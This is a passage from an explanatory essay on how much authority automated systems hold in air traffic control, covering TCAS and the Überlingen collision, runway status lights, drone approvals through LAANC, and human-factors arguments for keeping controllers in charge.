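If the computer at Dallas had turned an aircraft every time it raised an alert, most of the turns would have been unnecessary. Each would have added radio work and might have sent the aircraft towards a third aircraft. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers who had not acted before an alert typically waited 78 seconds before advising a pilot and 88 seconds before changing an aircraft's path. Prediction error is therefore a good reason not to connect today's conflict alert directly to the aircraft. But a computer can also wait, recalculating with each radar update until a conflict becomes either likely or urgent.

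Controllers have an advantage over the computer because they know which clearances they have just given and which they are about to give, though they don't know the future wind either, or what a private pilot outside their control will do. Much of the information about clearances could reach the computer. Tang's prototype got a good deal of it from published procedures, and controllers could type in the altitude clearances that these don't cover. Software that listens to the radio might pick up others, although speech recognition took about six seconds on average in early simulations in *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025), which is a long time when a collision may be 26 seconds away. A computer that issued the clearances itself would have all of them. Some of the information is missing only because a human makes the decisions and speaks them aloud, so this part of the case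 for human authority rests on a delay in getting information to the computer.

An automated controller would still have to allow for the rest of the uncertainty. Kent and colleagues' experimental agent does this by testing each manoeuvre against changes in wind, slow pilot responses and lost communications, but so far only in simplified simulations. NASA researchers have proposed a tool for conflicts less than two minutes away that would at first advise controllers and later act alone. Tang writes that the transition could take decades.

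Prediction error poorly explains which systems have authority today. Errors grow with time, so if they were the main obstacle, computers should have gained authority over the shortest predictions first. But the conflict alert used near airports looks only 40 seconds ahead and can only flash and sound a tone, even though pilots must normally obey TCAS, which deals with collisions less than 45 seconds away.

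## The collision-avoidance system that outranks the controller

American airlines began working towards an airborne collision-avoidance system in the 1950s. In 1981 the FAA chose TCAS, which relies on transponders, the radios that aircraft use to answer radar signals and report their altitude. The United States required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats from the end of 1993, and European states began to require it in 2000.

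### From a radio reply to an instruction

TCAS sends out a radio signal that nearby transponders answer. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. According to the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on the collision over Überlingen, TCAS tracks aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below.

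Every second, the computer estimates how long remains until the closest approach:

τ = range / closing speed

In the earlier conflict-detection notation, τ is −(**r·r**)/(**r·v**), while the exact time to closest approach is −(**r·v**)/(**v·v**). The two agree when the aircraft are on course to collide. For the pair in the earlier example, which would pass 4 miles apart after 2.5 minutes, τ is only a second and a half too long. TCAS uses the rougher formula because it needs only the distance and how fast the distance is shrinking. The equipment measures both well but bearing poorly.

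Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when τ, the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed, falls below 48 seconds and a resolution advisory when it falls below 35, provided the aircraft would also pass too close in altitude. Two jets closing at 960 knots cover 0.267 miles a second, so 35 seconds is about 9.3 miles. A jet overtaking another by 60 knots would not reach 35 seconds until it was 0.6 miles away. A small turn from there could bring them together very quickly, so TCAS also applies a minimum distance.

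The traffic advisory is a spoken "traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol on the display. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but may not manoeuvre on this warning alone. The resolution advisory typically tells them to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, and TCAS is designed on the assumption that they start within five seconds. If that isn't enough, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet a minute and allows them 2.5 seconds to respond. It never tells them to turn, because its bearing measurements are too imprecise.

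If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". A crew that responds on time has about 30 seconds to climb or descend at 25 feet a second, which moves the aircraft roughly 700 feet after allowing for the time needed to reach that rate. If the other crew does the same in the opposite direction, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart. If a pilot goes the wrong way, the other crew may be following their own advisory into his path.

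TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006 a business jet whose transponder was accidentally off collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, and TCAS gave neither crew a warning. TCAS also stops issuing resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is below about 900 feet. The jet and helicopter at Reagan National collided at around 300 feet, where TCAS could alert the jet's crew to traffic but could not issue an instruction to climb.

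### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Boeing 757 freighter flying north and a Tupolev 154 flying west were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace managed by controllers in Zurich. The freighter carried two pilots, and the Tupolev carried nine crew and 60 passengers, most of them children.

The Zurich controller had cleared the Boeing to climb to the altitude at which the Tupolev's crew later called in. The aircraft were still 64 miles apart when the crew called, and he did not notice that their paths would cross. The BFU calculated that he could have preserved the required separation by ordering a descent no later than 103 seconds before the collision, but he gave the order a minute after that.

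| Seconds before collision | Miles apart | TCAS in the Tupolev | TCAS in the Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | 8.5 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | 7.1 | "Climb, climb" | "Descend, descend" | Finishes the order |
| 29 | 5.7 | | | Repeats the order |
| 22 | 4.3 | | "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | 2.5 | | | Does not hear the Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent |
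| 8 | 1.5 | "Increase climb" | | |
| 0 | 0 | | | |

The Tupolev's commander that night was an instructor in the right-hand seat. He ordered a descent before the controller had finished speaking, and the pilot flying pushed the control column forward in the same second that TCAS called for a climb. Three seconds later another pilot, sitting behind them with no duties on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb". The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down.

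The controller repeated the order more firmly because the crew had not acknowledged it, and this ended the discussion. He added that there was traffic at two o'clock, to their right, at 36,000 feet. The Boeing was at ten o'clock, to their left, and already descending, so the instructor seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky.

The Boeing's copilot had just gone to the lavatory. The captain switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the advisory and descended as instructed. The radio channel was busy, so the crew could not report the manoeuvre until 23 seconds after the advisory. At that moment an Airbus crew was calling the controller on a second frequency. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved, and moved to another screen to deal with the Airbus. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent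 until eight seconds before the collision.

The Boeing's pilots might have realised that both aircraft were descending. *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, a set of appendices that includes a chart of the last minute, shows that the Boeing's cockpit recording also captured the controller's orders. But to use that information, the pilots would have had to work out which aircraft he was addressing while flying an urgent manoeuvre.

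TCAS can reverse its instructions if one crew goes the wrong way. The version on these aircraft did so only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both were descending at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so the computers kept strengthening the original advice. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died. A later version, 7.1, changed the reversal logic for this kind of encounter.

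The BFU judged that the controller's order, though late, would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended. The collision would probably also have been avoided if both crews had followed TCAS, since by the calculation above the aircraft would have passed well over 1,000 feet apart.

### The ground systems that night

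Technicians were changing the layout of Zurich's sectors and had put the radar system into a reduced mode. This disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know it was off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict alert on their own system about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to reach Zurich by phone. They did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, because their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

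Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest in a lounge, a practice that management had tolerated for years. (A Swiss court later convicted four managers.) The other controller had to plan and separate the traffic, guide the delayed Airbus towards its landing and cover some of the supervisor's duties, using two screens with different scales. The BFU named the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's descent as the immediate causes, and the night staffing and the muddled international rules for TCAS as systemic ones.

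A working ground alert would probably have let the controller fix the problem before TCAS became involved. TCAS kept working while the ground systems around him were failing because it shared no equipment with them. That independence also meant that his screen did not show what TCAS had instructed the crews to do.

### The Japanese near miss

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard had nearly collided in much the same way. A trainee controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but gave the instruction to a Boeing 747. TCAS told the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain obeyed the controller and the DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

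The trainee's supervisor then tried to order the 747 to climb, but used a flight number that did not exist. It was mid-afternoon, and the 747's crew saw the other aircraft in time to swerve. The aircraft missed each other by about 135 metres, and the manoeuvre injured 100 people. At Überlingen it was a dark, moonless night, and the Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights but could not judge its altitude from them.

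In July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision, the Japanese investigators published their report, in which they asked ICAO to state clearly that TCAS takes precedence over a controller. The BFU made a similar recommendation that autumn.

### The rule before and after

Before Überlingen, ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict. ICAO did warn against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory, but it put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. In its guidance, the FAA told American pilots to respond to advisories immediately. The European guidance was also clear, but only a recommendation.

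The Tupolev's flight manual gave conflicting guidance. It prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but it also described following the controller's instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision. Its table of responses to TCAS was headed "recommendation". The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft but had never practised with it in a simulator, and the airline said its pilots had never received a real advisory. This makes it easier to understand why they followed the controller, who could apparently see the whole situation, had given them a reason to descend, and had then insisted.

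The BFU argued that following a resolution advisory is the only sensible response, because the system works only if every crew complies. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, and pilots must now follow an advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

The controller's side of the rule was largely in place by 2002. The controller must stay out of a manoeuvre that the crew has reported, apart from telling the crew about other traffic, and ceases to be responsible for separating that aircraft from any others that the manoeuvre affects. Responsibility resumes in one of two ways:

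- The crew reports that it is back on its clearance, and the controller acknowledges this.
- The crew reports that it is returning to its clearance, the controller acknowledges this and issues a different one, and the crew acknowledges that.

Under the 2002 text, the controller's responsibility ended as soon as the aircraft left its clearance, even though he might not find out for some time, and at Überlingen he never did. Under the present rule, his responsibility ends only once the crew has reported the advisory, which is fairer to him, but he doesn't find out any sooner. Some countries now send resolution advisories automatically to controllers' screens, but ICAO has no provisions for how controllers should use them.

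### How well pilots comply

Resolution advisories are rare enough to surprise people, occurring about once every 1,000 flight hours on short- and medium-haul aircraft and once every 3,000 on long-haul aircraft. A pilot may go a year or more between them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, reported in 2017 that pilots followed about a quarter of them inaccurately. That figure doesn't show how dangerous the errors were. Climbing a little too slowly still helps avoid a collision, but descending when told to climb can cause one.

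The most serious kind of error has still occurred under the new rule. In 2011, near Fribourg in Switzerland, TCAS instructed an Airbus to descend and a business jet to climb, and both crews complied. Nine seconds later a controller told the business jet to descend, and its crew followed him instead. This time TCAS reversed its instructions and directed the Airbus to climb. Swiss investigators attributed the high risk of collision to the business jet crew's switch to following the controller.

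One remedy is to have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, as the Airbus system described earlier does. This deals with slow and clumsy responses, but a crew can still disconnect the autopilot to follow a controller's conflicting instruction.

TCAS chooses its advisories using rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers built a statistical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, then had a computer work out in advance the best advisory for each situation. The best advisory is the one with the lowest expected penalty, counting both collisions and unnecessary alarms. If, hypothetically, a collision counted as 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary advisory, an advisory would be worth issuing when it reduced the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. The FAA already lists the airliner version, ACAS Xa, among the systems it may permit in American airspace.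 ACAS Xa does not change the pilot's duty to obey advisories.

### Who decides during a resolution advisory?

In most cockpits, the aircraft keeps flying as before if the pilot ignores TCAS. TCAS is therefore advisory when judged by what happens if the human does nothing, and one could say that authority merely moved from the controller to a pilot under strict orders to follow the system's instructions.

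During a resolution advisory, the collision-avoidance computer determines whether the aircraft climbs or descends and how fast, and the pilot has to follow its instruction. The pilot's role doesn't seem enough to make the system advisory. A controller's clearance also has no effect until a pilot acts on it, and nobody calls controllers advisory for that reason.

The pilot can still refuse a manoeuvre that would be unsafe. The Tupolev's manual, for example, gave the ground-proximity alarm priority over TCAS. But this exception gives pilots little reason to second-guess TCAS about the other aircraft. BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the last word, but observed that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

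The collision-avoidance system took authority from the controller, but for less than a minute at a time. When a collision was imminent, regulators gave up the principle that a human must always decide how aircraft avoid each other. They did so after experience had shown that letting pilots choose between the system's instructions and the controller's could kill people.

### What ordinary separation lacks

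Several features of TCAS made this transfer easier, and ordinary separation has few of them.

| | TCAS | Ordinary separation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds | Usually minutes |
| Available moves | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | Headings, speeds, altitudes and routes |
| Sensors | Independent of the ground | Largely the same radar and flight plans that the controller uses |
| Task | Prevent one collision, then hand back | Keep all traffic apart and moving |
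| If the equipment fails | The controller still separates the aircraft | Something else has to take over at once |

Pilots are usually told to obey TCAS because time is short, and a crew that stops to consult the controller may use up the time it needs to escape. That is a good reason, but it can't be sufficient, because the conflict alert near airports works with about as little time and has no authority. The alert doesn't recommend a manoeuvre or reach the pilot directly, but engineers could make it do both.

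The limited choice of moves is more important. A TCAS manoeuvre usually displaces an aircraft by a few hundred feet, and the controller then sorts out the traffic. A computer that separated aircraft all day would have to account for how every turn affects other aircraft and the landing sequence. This makes the problem harder, though not different in kind. ACAS Xu, the new system's version for uncrewed aircraft, already includes turns among its manoeuvres.

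A backup needs independent sensors, but a computer doing the controller's ordinary job could use the controller's radar. That computer would still need an independent backup. TCAS would provide one, although designers may not count on it.

The last row of the table describes what is probably the largest obstacle. An airliner carries only one TCAS computer, and under the rules that BFU describes, it could keep flying for up to ten days with that computer broken. Regulators could tolerate this because a controller was still separating the traffic. A ground computer with authority over separation could not be out of service for even a minute unless another system or a controller was ready to take over. Engineers might eventually meet that requirement for reliability and backup, which would also apply to human controllers. Zurich had no adequate backup for its one controller on the night of the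 collision.

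## Runway lights and drone approvals that bypass the controller

TCAS gives its instructions from equipment on the aircraft. In the United States, two ground systems also bypass the controller. One turns on red lights in the pavement to warn pilots when a runway is unsafe to enter. The other, LAANC, gives drone operators approval to fly near airports, usually within seconds.

### What turns the lights red

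Runway Status Lights rely on the surveillance that large airports use to track traffic on the ground. At most of these airports, this is ASDE-X, which combines surface radar, approach radar and transponder signals into one picture. Software uses that picture to identify runways with fast traffic on or near them, and switches the lights on and off accordingly.

The FAA's *Runway Status Lights* describes two kinds of light. Runway entrance lights run along the centre of a taxiway, between the line where aircraft wait and the runway. They turn red when an arriving aircraft is about a mile from the start of the runway, or when a departing one reaches 30 knots. Takeoff hold lights extend 1,500 feet along the runway in front of an aircraft lined up to depart. They turn red only if another aircraft or a vehicle is on the runway or about to enter it.

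The lights at each taxiway go out two or three seconds before the aircraft on the runway gets there. Anyone waiting at the line needs longer than that to reach the runway, so the aircraft will have passed by then. Controllers anticipate in the same way, so lights that stayed on until the aircraft had passed would hold up traffic that controllers could safely move.

The entrance lights operate for every take-off and landing, whether or not anyone has made a mistake. AviationPros' *D/FW Tests Could Prevent Deadly Runway Accidents* puts the number of commands at up to 3,000 a day on a busy runway. At that rate, a system that was 99.9 per cent accurate would make three errors a day, and pilots might soon stop trusting it.

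### Why dark lights permit nothing

A pilot or driver who sees red must stop, even with a clearance to proceed, and call the tower. Dark lights give no permission.

| | Lights red | Lights dark |
|---|---|---|
| Controller has given a clearance | Stop and call the tower | Proceed |
| Controller has not given a clearance | Stop | Stop |

Pilots see dark lights both when the runway is safe and when the power has failed. If dark lights meant "go", a blown fuse could send one aircraft into the path of another. Because they don't, a failed system leaves the airport about as safe as it was before the lights were installed, provided that pilots and controllers haven't become less careful because of them.

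A mistaken red light briefly delays a waiting aircraft. It is more dangerous for an aircraft already accelerating for take-off, because braking hard at high speed is itself risky. The FAA therefore lets crews use their best judgement when stopping is impractical. A tower supervisor can also shut the system down if it disrupts traffic or seems unsafe.

The FAA calls the lights "advisory", but pilots must normally obey them, and no controller reviews the signal first. The same is true of a TCAS resolution advisory.

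### Did they reduce runway incursions?

A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without authority or by mistake. Engineers demonstrated the runway lights in Boston in the early 1990s, but surveillance at the time was not good enough. The main trial began at Dallas/Fort Worth in March 2005. The experimental system there cost $1.2 million, according to AVweb's *Runway Stop Lights Prove Useful At DFW*. The airport had already bought its own surface surveillance.

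*FAA's Implementation of Runway Status Lights* (2008), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports 10 incursions on the test runway in the 29 months before the trial and 3 in the 29 months after it began. If the lights had made no difference and traffic had stayed the same, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in 20. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single runway with no comparison runway. If the airport picked that runway after an unusually bad spell, incursions would probably have fallen even without the lights.

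In a more persuasive incident from the trial, a ground controller mistakenly cleared an aircraft to cross the runway while the lights were red. The lights prompted the pilot to question the clearance, and the controller cancelled it, along with another aircraft's clearance to land.

Later evidence covers more airports. AVweb's *FAA Completes Runway Status Lights Rollout* reports that the FAA found the average incursion rate fell by 52 per cent at the 15 airports that had the lights in 2017. The FAA also counted 15,484 "potential saves", which cannot mean averted collisions, because runway collisions were never nearly that common. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed the lights, studied 167 past incursions and judged that the system might have prevented or mitigated three-quarters of them.

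The FAA planned to equip 22 airports with the lights by 2011 and finished with 20 in 2019. The lights need surface surveillance, which only about 35 major airports have, and installing them requires drilling into runways and taxiways. The FAA also had limited enthusiasm for them. AVweb's *Runway Red Lights* quotes the agency's acting administrator at the time calling them "a stopgap measure" that leaves problems such as closely spaced runways unsolved.

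The controllers' union does not seem to have been an obstacle at Dallas. Its local representative told the DOT Office of Inspector General that the lights did not affect controllers' duties.

### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

Just after 11:37 p.m., an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died. The truck was leading a convoy to an emergency on another aircraft, and a controller had cleared it to cross.

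The entrance lights were working. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), they turned red about 33 seconds before the collision, while the truck was stopped some 460 feet from the runway. The controller cleared the truck to cross 13 seconds later, when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground. He then told the truck to stop, but it kept accelerating and passed the holding line at about 24 mph while the lights were still red. They went out about three seconds before the impact, as the truck reached the edge of the runway.

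ASDE-X also has an alarm for controllers, but it never sounded. The alarm had to match the jet's track with the truck's. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, and they were so close together that their radar images kept merging, so the system had no reliable track for the truck. The entrance lights, a simpler system, gave the right signal because they needed only the jet's track, and that signal went directly to the people who had to stop.

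Investigators have not established why the truck kept going. In WTOP News' *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026), the former airline pilot John Cox says the truck should never have entered the runway with the lights on, whatever the controller had said. Another safety expert, Jeff Guzzetti, says the lights may have been hard to see on wet pavement in the dark. If the crew did see them, they had to choose between an automatic signal and what a controller had told them, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen. The rule was clearer this time, since the FAA tells drivers not to cross red lights even with a clearance.

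The lights face traffic on the taxiway, so controllers may not be able to see them from the tower. A computer could warn a controller who clears someone to cross against red, but the controller gives the clearance by voice, so the computer would first need some way to register it.

Transponders on the trucks would have helped the tower's alarm without taking authority from anyone. The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended in October 2007 that the FAA encourage airports to fit them, and repeated the recommendation in its 2008 audit. The Associated Press's *Fire truck in LaGuardia crash lacked equipment* reports that in May 2025 the FAA urged airports to fit them. LaGuardia's trucks still had none ten months later.

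The airport had another close call on 7 October 2026, when a business jet reportedly took off without clearance while an airliner was approaching an intersecting runway. The two came within about 1,000 feet of each other, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*. The FAA once planned to test a third kind of light for conflicts between intersecting runways, but the system it completed has only the entrance and hold lights.

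### Drone approvals from a map

A drone pilot needs the FAA's permission to fly in controlled airspace around an airport. FAA staff used to handle these requests by hand, and pilots could wait weeks or months. In 2017 the agency began testing LAANC, the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability, which answers most requests automatically.

It relies on facility maps, which divide the airspace around an airport into a grid of cells no more than about a mile across. For each cell, air traffic staff decide in advance how high a drone may fly without further study. The ceilings range from zero, typically close to the runways, to 400 feet above the ground. Drone pilots apply through apps run by private companies that the FAA has approved. The software compares the request with the map and checks for temporary flight restrictions.

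Suppose a roof inspector wants to fly at 150 feet between 2 and 4 p.m., in a cell with a ceiling of 200 feet. Because the height is below the ceiling and no restriction applies, the app authorises the flight within seconds. Controllers in the tower can see the approval, but none of them has reviewed the request.

Suppose the inspector needs to fly at 300 feet to photograph a taller building next door. The software can't approve that. A pilot flying under Part 107, the FAA's commercial drone rules, can ask for further coordination, which sends the request to a manager at the air traffic facility. The pilot has to apply at least three days ahead, and the manager may refuse. In a cell with a ceiling of zero, every request has to go through this process.

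LAANC decides whether a drone may enter the airspace, but it does not separate the drone from other aircraft. It can approve two drones for the same cell at the same time. The pilots must watch their drones, keep them apart and give way to crewed aircraft.

### Removing conflicts before take-off

Once a drone flies out of its operator's sight, the operator can no longer avoid collisions by watching it. Uncrewed traffic management is meant to handle these flights without controllers, mostly by resolving conflicts between drones before they take off.

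An operator's software describes a planned flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. A service working for the operator compares these blocks with the ones that other operators' services have already published. Two flights conflict only if their blocks overlap in area, height and time.

For example, suppose one delivery drone has reserved the air above a school between 200 and 300 feet from 10:00 to 10:04. A second operator wants to cross the same block between 10:03 and 10:07. The two overlap for one minute, so the second operator's software delays the flight by at least that long or plans another route. It then publishes the new plan so other operators can check theirs against it. If a drone later strays from its blocks, its service alerts the others nearby.

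These services are in commercial use. In 2024 the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly beyond visual line of sight in the same airspace near Dallas, using such services to keep their drones apart. The software decides how the drones will avoid one another, and no controller approves the result. But most of this is what ICAO calls strategic conflict management, which is already largely automated for airliners. It takes place before the flight, when a drone can wait on the ground.

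### The rule for flights beyond visual line of sight

The United States still has no general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Most commercial operators need an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In November 2026 the FAA still used a waiver to approve one company's flights from Louisiana to an offshore oil platform, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). Lack of experience is not the main problem, since ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* counts more than 48,000 such flights in the first phase of one FAA trial programme.

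The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by presidential order and sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still unfinished on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress.

DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over who must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, and flights in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. One argument for putting the burden on aircraft that broadcast nothing is that a drone can avoid an aircraft whose position it receives. But a pilot can hardly yield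 to a small drone he can't see. Ryan adds that Congress's audit office found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

### What the exceptions have in common

The runway lights can only forbid a movement, but LAANC grants permission, so that limit can't explain why both systems bypass the controller. Low stakes don't explain it either. A small drone at 150 feet in a pre-approved cell is unlikely to hurt many people, whereas the deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, was a collision between two airliners on a runway.

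Neither system took over a controller's existing work. The runway lights supplemented the controller's clearance, and no controller had ever kept delivery drones apart. LAANC did replace people, but they processed applications rather than directing traffic. These exceptions are therefore weaker evidence about airliners, because no one had to give up a job that was already being done well.

Both systems also have very few possible outputs, and people can work out the consequences of each in advance. An array of lights is either red or dark, and a drone request is either within the map's limits or not. A controller has far more choices. If each of 10 aircraft in a sector could take any of five headings, there would be nearly 10 million combinations, before counting speeds and altitudes.

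When one of these systems makes a mistake, someone else can usually still prevent harm. If the runway lights wrongly stay dark, an aircraft still needs the controller's clearance to cross, and a drone's pilot must still avoid other aircraft after LAANC approves the flight. Regulators have evidently accepted automatic decisions without human approval where the choices are narrow and a human or another system can guard against mistakes.

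### Could airliners be handled this way?

Letting a computer block clearances is less safe in the air than on the ground. An aircraft at a holding line can wait as long as necessary, but an airliner at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, and the computer might block a turn that would have kept it clear of other traffic. A veto would make sense only when the aircraft's present path is safe for the next few minutes, as it often would be when the blocked clearance is a climb through another aircraft's altitude. The computer could intercept such a clearance only if the controller sent it by data link instead of speaking it.

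Drones can have the lowest 400 feet largely to themselves because airliners use it only near airports. Separate airspace is hardly an option for airliners, which need the same runways and many of the same routes as one another.

The LAANC model is more promising. People could set conditions under which a computer approves a pilot's request on its own, and the computer would pass all other requests to the controller. It might, for instance, grant a new cruising altitude if it predicts that no other aircraft near that altitude will come within 20 miles during the next 20 minutes. The required separation is 5 miles, which leaves 15 miles for error, enough to cover a 45-knot error in the two aircraft's predicted relative speed for the whole 20 minutes.

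Letting software clear piloted aircraft would still be harder than automating drone approvals. The altitude ceilings on a drone map stay the same for hours, but traffic moves and pilots turn to avoid storms. The software and the controller would each need to receive the other's clearances immediately. The software would also have to meet a much higher assurance level than a drone app.

The wide margin would also limit the benefit, because aircraft would meet the 20-mile condition mostly in quiet airspace, where controllers need the least help. A margin of 7 or 8 miles would be useful in busy sectors, but the computer would then be subject to the same prediction errors that make conflict alerts unreliable. Quiet airspace would still be a sensible place to start, since a controller there would have time to notice and correct a bad approval.

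## The human-factors case for keeping the controller in charge

A computer could safely approve routine requests in quiet airspace if the controller were paying enough attention to catch its mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long doubted that controllers would. They don't need to show that computers are bad at separating aircraft, because their argument is about what happens to the controller while the computer is doing the job well. It has four premises:

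1. People who only monitor traffic become less aware of it than people who direct it.
2. Skills decay when people stop using them.
3. Automation allows more aircraft into the same airspace.
4. Sooner or later the automation will fail, and a controller will have to take over.

A controller who has lost awareness and skill takes longer to recover from a failure, and denser traffic leaves less time to do it. With enough automation, recovery would take longer than the time available.

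A National Research Council panel, which the FAA had asked to study automation, made this argument in reports published in 1997 and 1998. In the first, the panel argued that some system failure is inevitable however well engineers design and test the equipment. In the second, it gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach facility with a backhoe, an event no reliability analyst is likely to have predicted.

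### Time needed and time available

The hypothetical cases below illustrate the margin the National Research Council describes between the time available and the time needed. In each, the automation fails and the controller has to separate every aircraft in a sector by hand. Times are in seconds.

| | Had been directing, normal traffic | Had been monitoring, normal traffic | Had been monitoring, double traffic |
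|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the sector | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Notice the failure | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Work out where everyone is going | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Find a solution to the first conflict | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Radio the clearance and wait for the turn | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Time needed** | **80** | **150** | **225** |
| **Time available before the first conflict** | **240** | **240** | **60** |
| **Margin** | **160** | **90** | **−165** |

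The time available falls so sharply in the last column because conflicts involve pairs of aircraft. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs and 24 make 276, so conflicts occur about four times as often if the traffic is otherwise similar.

A controller who has been monitoring the aircraft needs 70 seconds longer than one who has been directing them, but still has a minute and a half to spare. Doubling the traffic reduces that margin much more. Even a controller who had been directing the aircraft all along, and still needed only 80 seconds, would then be too late.

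A typical response time can also obscure the risk that slower controllers will respond too late. If a slow controller takes twice as long as the typical one, the middle case goes from having 90 seconds to spare to being 60 seconds too late. The panel warned policymakers that models based on median response times could produce very different results from models based on the longest ones.

The panel had little data for such a calculation. It drew a curve showing recovery time rising with the level of automation but called it hypothetical, and it said the rate at which controllers' skills decay was not well known. It also expected automation to help in some ways. Automation that spreads out bunches of aircraft can increase capacity without making the traffic denser overall. A controller with less routine work may have more attention for the traffic, and one who relies on the computer to predict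 conflicts may get worse at predicting them but better at solving them.

### The panel's limit and its conditions

The panel wanted computers only to suggest options for the riskier decisions, partly because of what people do well and badly. Controllers are poor at watching for rare events, projecting several flight paths at once and holding information in their heads. They are good at solving unfamiliar problems, especially when they have accurate information. The panel therefore wanted computers to gather and combine information, and people to keep making the decisions. If a computer made the decisions instead, the controller would have to watch for its mistakes, which people do badly.

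People can become worse at monitoring automation as it becomes more reliable. The panel cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people were worse at detecting failures in a task when highly reliable automation performed it than when they did it themselves. The effect was greatest when they had other tasks to do. The crew of a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket also missed an automation failure. The ship's satellite navigation failed without an obvious warning, and the ship drifted slowly off course while the crew did not check the other instruments that would have shown the drift.

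The panel did not rule out going further. Anyone who wanted a computer to make the riskier decisions would have to show that the design:

- prevented controllers from losing vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork
- counteracted complacency
- allowed recovery from a failure
- provided a way to resolve the conflict if aircraft lost separation.

Developers would also have to test the tools in simulations with real controllers, introduce them gradually and watch closely for problems. These conditions are demanding, but a developer could try to meet them, so the panel meant its limit to depend on the evidence.

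The panel also suggested letting controllers adjust the amount of automation to suit their workload. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* tested a related idea in which the system stepped in by itself. More of this support made participants more frustrated and less accepting of it, and did not improve their workload ratings. Participants didn't control when the system stepped in, so the result doesn't refute the panel's idea, but it suggests that sharing decisions with automation is harder than it may seem.

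The panel also recommended that recovery from a failure not depend on skills that are likely to degrade. The usual response is to keep controllers in practice, but a designer could also satisfy the recommendation with a backup other than the controller.

### Experiments on monitoring

The FAA tested the effect on awareness at its own laboratory with 16 experienced controllers from 12 American centres, in a study reported in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999). Each controller worked four half-hour simulations, directing traffic as usual in two and monitoring aircraft that kept themselves separated in the other two. Aircraft entered the sector about once a minute in the heavy scenarios and once every two minutes in the light ones.

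During each run, a researcher phoned the controller with questions such as which of two aircraft was higher. Controllers could look at the screen before answering, so a slow answer suggested that they didn't already have a good grasp of the traffic. When monitoring heavy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as in any other of the three conditions. They also remembered the positions of fewer aircraft after monitoring than after directing.

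The controllers found monitoring less work and did not think their awareness had suffered. This is worrying, because people who don't notice they have lost track of the traffic have no reason to compensate.

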